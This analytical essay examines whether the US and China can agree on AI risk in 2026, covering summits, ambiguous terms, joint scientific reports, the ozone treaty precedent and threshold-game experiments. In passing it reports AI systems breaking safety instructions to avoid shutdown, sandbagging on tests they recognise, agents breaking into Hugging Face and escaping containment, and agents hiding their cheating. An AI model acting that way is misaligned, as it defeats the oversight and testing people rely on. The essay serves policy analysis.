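Agreement is closest on misuse by terrorists and criminals. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a planned protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from such groups. In July the chair of China's World AI Conference also called for cooperation against them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Such misuse is also the easiest danger to agree on, because neither state has to slow its own AI development to oppose it.

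Cyberattack looks like a shared danger too, but each government suspects the other's technology. AsiaOne reports that Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them. US government researchers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

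Chinese leaders say more about loss of control than American leaders do. Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July conference speech to safety, and asked countries to keep AI under human control. The American plan of 2025 funds research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But Xiao lists the dominant concerns in the two American documents of June 2026 as cybersecurity, infrastructure, national security, military applications and malicious use, and does not include loss of control.

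Neither the United States nor China has promised much restraint in military use of AI. The American memorandum makes adopting AI the first of its four aims and orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

### Being first, or using AI most widely

Trump describes AI's reward as a prize for the winner of a race. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," he said in July 2026, as Asia Times (2026) reports. According to *特朗普重新定义AI* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, he repeated the idea at the UN General Assembly in September and added that he would not stifle a technology that he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Bessent says that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a view that makes the risk another reason to race.

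Chinese officials more often describe AI's reward as something to spread through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued at a panel in June 2026 that the country's advantage lies in having more factories, more kinds of industry and business owners who watch their costs, not in building the largest model. He said American investors bet on a few model companies, while Chinese investors put their money into applications.

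Some observers conclude that the United States and China are pursuing different goals in AI. That would help cooperation, because a government that expects its gains to come from using AI in factories loses little if another country develops the most advanced systems first.

But several Chinese companies are aiming for the frontier. Xiao notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both discussed artificial general intelligence in public. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. When China's Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close it came to the best American systems. American officials suspect that Chinese firms made this progress partly by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That would make the progress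 less impressive but wouldn't change the companies' aims.

Companies are not governments, and the emphasis on wide use may still reflect what Beijing wants, but it may also reflect China's limited computing power. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Tanner and colleagues cite, puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. A government with a fifth of its rival's computing power has good reason to stress wide use, the contest it can win. China's behaviour when it can get more chips is one way to tell preference from necessity. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. That suggests Beijing is willing to reach the frontier more slowly in return for independence, though Bessent has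 an interest in playing down Chinese demand.

The contrast also oversimplifies the American position. At the UN's talks on AI governance in July, the White House's representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Some Chinese scholars also doubt AI's rewards. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that heavy spending on AI, especially in America, has raised productivity among software developers and data centre operators but hardly anywhere else.

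The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. The Chinese government talks more about using AI and less about winning a race than the American government does, but some of China's leading companies share their American competitors' goals. The evidence does not show that Beijing would turn down a superintelligence if one of those companies came close to building it. An American president who believes the two countries are in a single race will act on that belief whether or not Xi shares it.

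### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Both leaders spoke about AI on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States would not allow regulation that stifled it.

News agencies differ on which kind of AI regulation Trump said he opposed at APEC. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, which would cover strict American laws as well as international ones. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu, has "globalist" instead. "Globalist" is more likely to be correct, since at the UN two months earlier Trump had rejected any global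 mechanism for restricting AI.

Xi told the same audience that AI is an engine of growth and urged the region to use it to upgrade its industries. Of the two leaders, only Trump mentions danger in the IANS report of the session.

When Xi met Trump, he urged both countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). This appears in a single sentence, after remarks on Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. In the same account, Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

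The American accounts of the meeting describe more agreement. Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. 杨 and 王 mention no such agreement. Also on November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. He had given his speech against regulation the day before. His speech and his comment to reporters are consistent if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to rules that he and Xi make between themselves. He may also have made a vague conversation sound like an agreement.

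Neither Xi nor Trump had changed his position much since their White House summit in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the summit Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

### The same words, with different meanings

Xi's sentence in Shenzhen is hard to translate because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety, which is mostly about accidents, and security, which is mostly about attacks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both used "safety" in their headlines, but the EconoTimes text used "security risks". An American official may therefore hear only a worry about runaway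 systems when a Chinese official also means hacking, foreign surveillance or forbidden political content.

"Human control" can mean at least two things: that a person makes the decision to attack, or that people can correct an AI system and shut it down. A commander who approves every strike a model recommends, when nobody understands how the model chose the targets, would satisfy the first meaning but not the second. Xi's phrase is broad enough for both. Bessent's promise concerns the first, and its scope is uncertain because in one interview he applied it both to "any military decisions" and to the launch of a "major military operation", which could differ by thousands of decisions a day.

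The newest problem is the term "super intelligence", which used to mean only AI far above human ability. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The White House announced that Xi had agreed to use the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Two months later, 杨 and 王 used the new term when they reported Trump's remarks and the old one when they reported Xi's. A joint promise about "super intelligence" might now cover any AI, from existing chatbots to systems that nobody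 has built.

At the Beijing summit of May 2026, the United States and China both endorsed "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that the governments meant different things by the term. Liu calls the ambiguity mutually useful, and for talks it probably is, since each side can report success at home. But it would be a serious defect in a commitment that one side wanted to check.

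### Publics and experts

Public opinion is a poor guide to what the Chinese and American governments believe about AI. In *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*, an online poll of 23,685 adults in 32 countries conducted in April and May 2024, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Yet China's leader talks more about control, while the American leader promises not to hold AI back. The question was also about products and services, and somebody who likes a translation app may still fear a superintelligence. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than China's population as a whole.

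Experts disagree with the public and with each other. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts can be optimistic about the next two decades and still fear disaster. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

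These experts influence government policy only if officials listen to them. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies and universities know most about frontier risks while governments hold the power to act. Chinese policymakers may therefore never hear that a laboratory director in their country fears losing control of AI.

### Governments that fear being left out

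Many other states worry most about being excluded from AI. Before the UN's July talks, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the talks should prioritise. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with acquiring the skills and infrastructure to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions are not a representative sample, and a government that asks for computing power may also fear catastrophe. But the governments' priority makes sense, because the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power that the UN's panel counted.

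A government in this position has reason to distrust limits on frontier AI. A pause that left the United States and China far ahead would keep it near the bottom, and its hospitals' access to the best models might depend on a licensing system. Both countries are competing for the support of such governments. By the summer of 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 had joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

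China has some of the same fear. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, argues that Washington wants global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and that China's real concern is access to technology. If many officials in Beijing agree, they will see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep China in second place.

### Telling concern from positioning

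Trump's and Xi's public positions are roughly what each country's place in the AI race would lead its leader to say. Calls for restraint and shared rules benefit the state that is behind, while the leading state gains from rejecting them. The two men could hold identical private views about catastrophe and still have given the speeches they gave. Xi also gave his July speech on safety at the conference where China launched its new organisation, so he had an audience to win over.

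Words and actions that harm a government's other interests are better evidence of what it believes. In the 2025 framework, Chinese authorities warned that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, make misuse easier to spread. The warning is awkward for Chinese developers because such models dominate the country's AI industry, although the authorities have not stopped them from releasing more. Tanner and colleagues list a July commentary by Kerry on the US administration's embargo of Anthropic's latest models, which in Kerry's view badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The administration would hardly have imposed the embargo if it thought AI risk was imaginary, but it may have feared what foreigners would do with the models more than the models themselves.

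A government that was seriously afraid of AI would probably know what it wanted from its rival, but Xiao complained in September that Beijing had yet to set out a clear agenda for the renewed talks. Chinese leaders may be less worried than they sound, or they may lack the specialists to write an agenda, since China's technical capacity for measuring catastrophic risks is well behind America's, according to the QOSHE essay.

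A government's later actions also help show whether it was sincere. Chen argued in July that Trump's interest in talks was a tactic for the November elections, and predicted that containment of China would become more obvious afterward. Two weeks after the vote, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, which fits Chen's prediction, but Trump also went to Shenzhen and kept talking about AI. Beijing has not yet held back a leading Chinese model because it was dangerous, and Washington has not yet accepted a limit that would reduce its lead. Those choices would reveal the most about what each government believes.

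## How states come to agree on how dangerous a technology is

Governments can come to share a view of a technology's dangers in three ways: scientists from many countries write a joint report, experts who know one another advise several governments at once, or an event alarms everybody. All three were happening with AI in 2026. They would help the United States and China cooperate if the less worried government became more worried and the other could see the change.

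### Joint scientific reports

A joint report condenses published studies, test results and whatever companies disclose. Outside experts and governments' nominees comment on drafts, and officials get a text they can cite without having to take a rival's word. In the best-known case, the UN's climate panel, governments also approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but governments will find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. Governments do not approve the text of either of the two main AI reports.

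The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second and latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads a team of more than 30 writers. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union and the UN, nominated experts to advise them. The writers decide which advice to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility.

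The US Commerce Department backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2025. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition and then declined to back it, for reasons that remain unclear. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed drafts. China has a nominee on the advisory panel, and two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers, but no Chinese AI company is listed as an industry reviewer.

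Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

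The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members, two of them from China and two from the United States, serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and a full one is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. Members agree broadly with the text but need not endorse every point. They make no policy recommendations, because the chairs think these would politicise the evidence.

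In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. They also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share.

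The United States opposed the UN's AI panel from the start. In February, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia (WTOP, 2026). When the panel presented its findings in Geneva in July, the United States took part only at working level.

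China voted for the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI, but it is in English and for a mostly foreign readership. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, is a better guide to expert opinion in China. Researchers from two Beijing institutions and Cambridge led the work, and Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu contributed. The report treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks, and does not cover military AI. It lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk but describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as "insufficiently understood".

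Joint reports appear to influence how officials think. At an expert meeting in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that views of AI risk were converging, partly because of these two reports. They also noted that Bengio's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic harm) now appear in Chinese AI law. However, the remarks are anonymous, and two governments can use the same categories but disagree about how likely each harm is.

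The two reports are less independent than they look. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*. A sceptical government could dismiss both reports as the opinion of one group. Annual reports also go out of date quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows about three- to eightfold between annual reports.

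### Experts who advise several governments

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described how scientists can influence states through *epistemic communities*. These are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem turn to them for help. Some of the experts join ministries and delegations, and governments that listen to the same network begin to want similar things. This process can fail if the experts disagree, if a government ignores or replaces them, or if officials suspect them of serving a company or a foreign power.

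AI has international networks of experts, but they only partly meet Haas's four conditions. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, who include scholars at Oxford, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, agree that safety benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, so companies and countries are tempted to leave the cost to others. But they advocate no specific policy and warn that not every author agrees with every point.

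The field's most famous scientists disagree more sharply. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has ridiculed the idea. Experts cannot easily settle the matter by testing if models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Networks also have uneven access to governments, and one that reaches officials in only Washington or only Beijing can hardly bring the two together. Axios (2025) reported on a meeting about AI "red lines" during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The speakers included people from the Chinese and Canadian AI safety institutes, but no American officials.

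### The ozone treaty came before the proof

Haas's best-known case is the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

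Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and agreed to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs or natural air movements had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft were flying over the continent that month to find out. The results of those flights and a large scientific review in March 1988 settled most of the argument. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs.

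Haas credited the ozone agreement to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, with members in American agencies and the UN's environment programme. His account fits the United States, where officials close to these scientists pushed for deep cuts, but it fits Europe less well. European governments had the same scientific assessments, but several had large CFC producers at home and resisted deep cuts until late in the talks. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that the science needed interpreting and that the officials who interpreted it did much of the persuading. She also thought the Antarctic hole influenced the talks, whereas the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, maintained that they were based on global models.

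Whoever is right about the causes, the dates show that states can limit a dangerous technology before the science is settled. Negotiators did need to agree that the harm was plausible and serious, and they wrote regular scientific reviews into the treaty so that they could tighten the limits as evidence came in. An AI agreement could copy that design, starting with modest limits and a date for reviewing them.

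But the economics of CFCs were unusually favorable to cooperation. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports an official American estimate that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion even if it cut CFCs on its own, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. A country facing those figures will hold back whatever others do, like the state with a C above 6.3 in the earlier worked example. No government has comparable figures for AI, and AI, unlike a refrigerator gas, has military value.

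### When players know where disaster begins

Laboratory experiments suggest that the scientific question governments most need to settle is where the threshold for disaster lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups play a game in which they could avoid a climate disaster by paying enough between them. Groups cooperated well even when they did not know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation broke down when they did not know the threshold at which it would begin.

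Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold a group could face and still cooperate. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Players first announced non-binding pledges and then chose how many chips to buy. The threshold averaged 150 chips in each of the five versions of the game, and ten groups played each version.

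| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | None, though one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

The sudden collapse between the second and third rows follows from how much an extra chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range ten chips wide, each extra chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, a tenth of the €15 loss. An expensive chip costs only €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back, so it is worth buying. In a range 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by 5 percentage points and is worth only €0.75 to the buyer. A selfish player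 will not buy it, although the reduced risk is worth €7.50 to the ten players together. The players are in something like a stag hunt when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better science will gradually produce more cooperation. Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 did not save any of the groups, and science helped only when it became very precise.

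Other experiments mostly agree that uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation harder. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), every group that was told the exact threshold succeeded, and groups generally did worse when it was uncertain. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A vague warning of catastrophe may therefore encourage more cooperation than a warning of gradual harm.

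Students playing for a few euros are very different from governments. Every player in these games also knew the same odds, so the experiments test behavior under shared uncertainty rather than under the disagreement that seems to exist between Washington and Beijing, which may place the threshold at different levels.

### Does AI have a trigger point?

There is no known amount of computing power or test score at which AI becomes catastrophic. South Korean and Chinese rules use a figure of 10^26 operations, which has no known connection to a point of danger. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no such figure.

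Capabilities indicate danger more directly than training compute does, since a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous however little computing power it took to train. But capabilities are hard to measure. The UN panel notes that leading developers restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and that no outsider verifies those thresholds. A model that recognises a test can also do badly on purpose, so a state might pass a dangerous threshold despite reassuring test scores. The threshold can also change, because how capable a model must be to escape control depends on the safeguards around it, which may get better or worse.

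The arithmetic of the poker chips also applies to uncertainty about which AI upgrade would be dangerous. Suppose a government believes that one of the next 20 upgrades to its best model will be uncontrollable, with each equally likely to be the one. The next upgrade then carries a 5% chance of disaster, which the government may accept in return for a lead over its rival. If it knew that the dangerous upgrade was one of the next two, the chance would be 50%. AI is harder than the climate game in one way, because a single state could cause the disaster for everyone, however careful the others were.

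Governments could draw an artificial line instead, for example by banning any model that can copy itself to other computers in an agreed test. Inspectors would then have something definite to check. But a state that crossed the line by a little would probably suffer no immediate harm, so fear of disaster would not deter it, and states would need to create penalties of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about the climate when the threshold is uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as a successful example.

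Some climate scholars doubt that thresholds help persuade governments. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action, and calls for more specific language. For AI, that would favour discussing specific abilities that officials can see demonstrated. Hacking is the clearest case, because people can test whether a software flaw found by a model is real.

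### Alarming events, and what changed in Washington

An alarming event brings a concrete case of the danger directly to leaders' attention. Journalists report it and legislators demand answers, as they did about nuclear power after Chernobyl. But each government may draw its own lesson or blame its rival, and attention fades. A catastrophe large enough to convince everyone might come too late for their agreement to help.

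A company's disclosure, rather than a disaster, seems to have influenced Washington most in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

Before then, the US government had shown little interest in international work on AI risk. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes US opposition, at the Security Council in September 2025, to every multilateral initiative on governing AI. In February 2026 the US declined to back Bengio's report and voted against the UN panel.

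After April the US government intervened repeatedly at home. In May its AI testers announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A June executive order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Officials also had Anthropic restrict two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it before its public launch on July 9.

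The evidence linking the April disclosure to these decisions is good but circumstantial. The order came within two months, and the clearinghouse addresses almost exactly the problem Anthropic had disclosed. But there were other causes. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) attributes the pressure on Anthropic to a hacking incident linked to China. Government testers had also held agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, so their interest was not new. An inside account of how the White House reached its decisions would be much stronger evidence than the sequence of events.

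The change was also narrow, because Washington began to treat the strongest models as a cybersecurity problem but did not become warmer toward the UN or visibly more worried about loss of control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, members of Congress demanded urgent action. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it. An unpublished framework may make American models safer, but Beijing can't learn from it which risks worry Washington.

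The effect on China is harder to judge. Some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only when they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought that American actions and new models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

In a speech to the UN Security Council on September 23, Bengio tried to use the year's incidents to create shared alarm about AI. He told members that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue that month, but Trump and Xi had already decided in May to start talks.

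## Official talks and technical exchange between rival states

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, the second attempt at official AI talks between the United States and China. The first, under Joe Biden, produced one meeting in Geneva in 2024 and then lapsed. Governments can already read each other's speeches, plans and research papers, so talks are worth holding only if they add something to these sources.

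Official talks are more useful for work that doesn't depend on either side's word than for exchanging promises. In the earlier stag hunt, even a state that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it gains by promising restraint. A sincere state would make the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of state it faces. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this weakness in 1990.

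Officials can settle what their terms mean. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Officials need agreed definitions even when leaders don't, because they have to decide whether a particular event was an "AI incident".

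Talks can also show officials what the other side fears. In private, they can ask follow-up questions and notice which subject the other delegation keeps returning to, whereas leaders give speeches to several audiences at once.

A government also needs to know whom to talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. An American tester with an urgent question about a Chinese model could easily reach a diplomat who does not understand it, or an engineer who may not be allowed to answer. Chinese specialists also need permission to engage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), says official talks give them a "green light from the top".

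Finally, specialists can work out how to check compliance with a limit before states have agreed to one. American and Soviet scientists did this for limits on nuclear tests, with mixed results.

### The US-China talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, as Fudan University recounts. Their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement and announced no project.

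MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the talks for China, with support from the ministries responsible for science, industry and the internet. In Geopolitechs' view, China treated the dialogue much as it had treated climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse. If so, sending more Chinese engineers would not have solved the problem,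 because the delegations had come for different purposes.

Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues say the two also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the sentence the White House announced covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI in, for example, early warning. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government would have kept humans in control anyway, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. The commitment will probably last, since neither side wants to break it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that they could agree to limits they would rather not accept.

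The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025 and resumed only after the Beijing summit of May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to a government-to-government dialogue, but the White House had not yet formally announced the agreement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

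By July, Quartz (2026) had reported that Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier risks and intellectual property protection to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Bessent and Chinese officials met in New York the weekend before the summit and worked on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under that arrangement.

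So in both capitals, economic officials had taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had led in 2024. One advantage is that Bessent has authority at home over part of what he discusses, because the June executive order gave the Treasury a leading role in AI security. But trade officials are used to exchanging concessions, and either side could suspend the AI talks to get its way on tariffs.

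The Washington summit of September 23 to 25 produced the clearest texts. The table shows the American and Chinese accounts of each meeting side by side.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | "Candid and constructive"; raised misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector |
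| **Beijing, May 2026** | No formal announcement at first; Bessent described a planned protocol to keep models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
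| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | "Minimum guardrails"; humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control; no mention of a military agreement |

The September texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology and "by" instead of "in". This suggests that officials negotiated the wording line by line. In the other cases, each government described the meeting in its own way. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI will work. The September texts are therefore the better model for a commitment that outsiders can later hold both sides to.

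Even in September, the two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. Two days after the texts appeared, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States has opposed the UN's work on AI.

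### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still to come. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But the published accounts of Shenzhen describe only the two leaders talking and don't mention specialists comparing tests, which Bessent had led people to expect.

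The leaders' next meeting, their fourth of the year, is planned for the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. AsiaOne reports that they are likely to finish work there on tariff cuts and a trade truce, and mentions no AI business. Global Governance Media's guide to the event, *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists support for "super intelligence" among its themes, which sounds more like promoting the technology than limiting it. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing sources, that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw Miami mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

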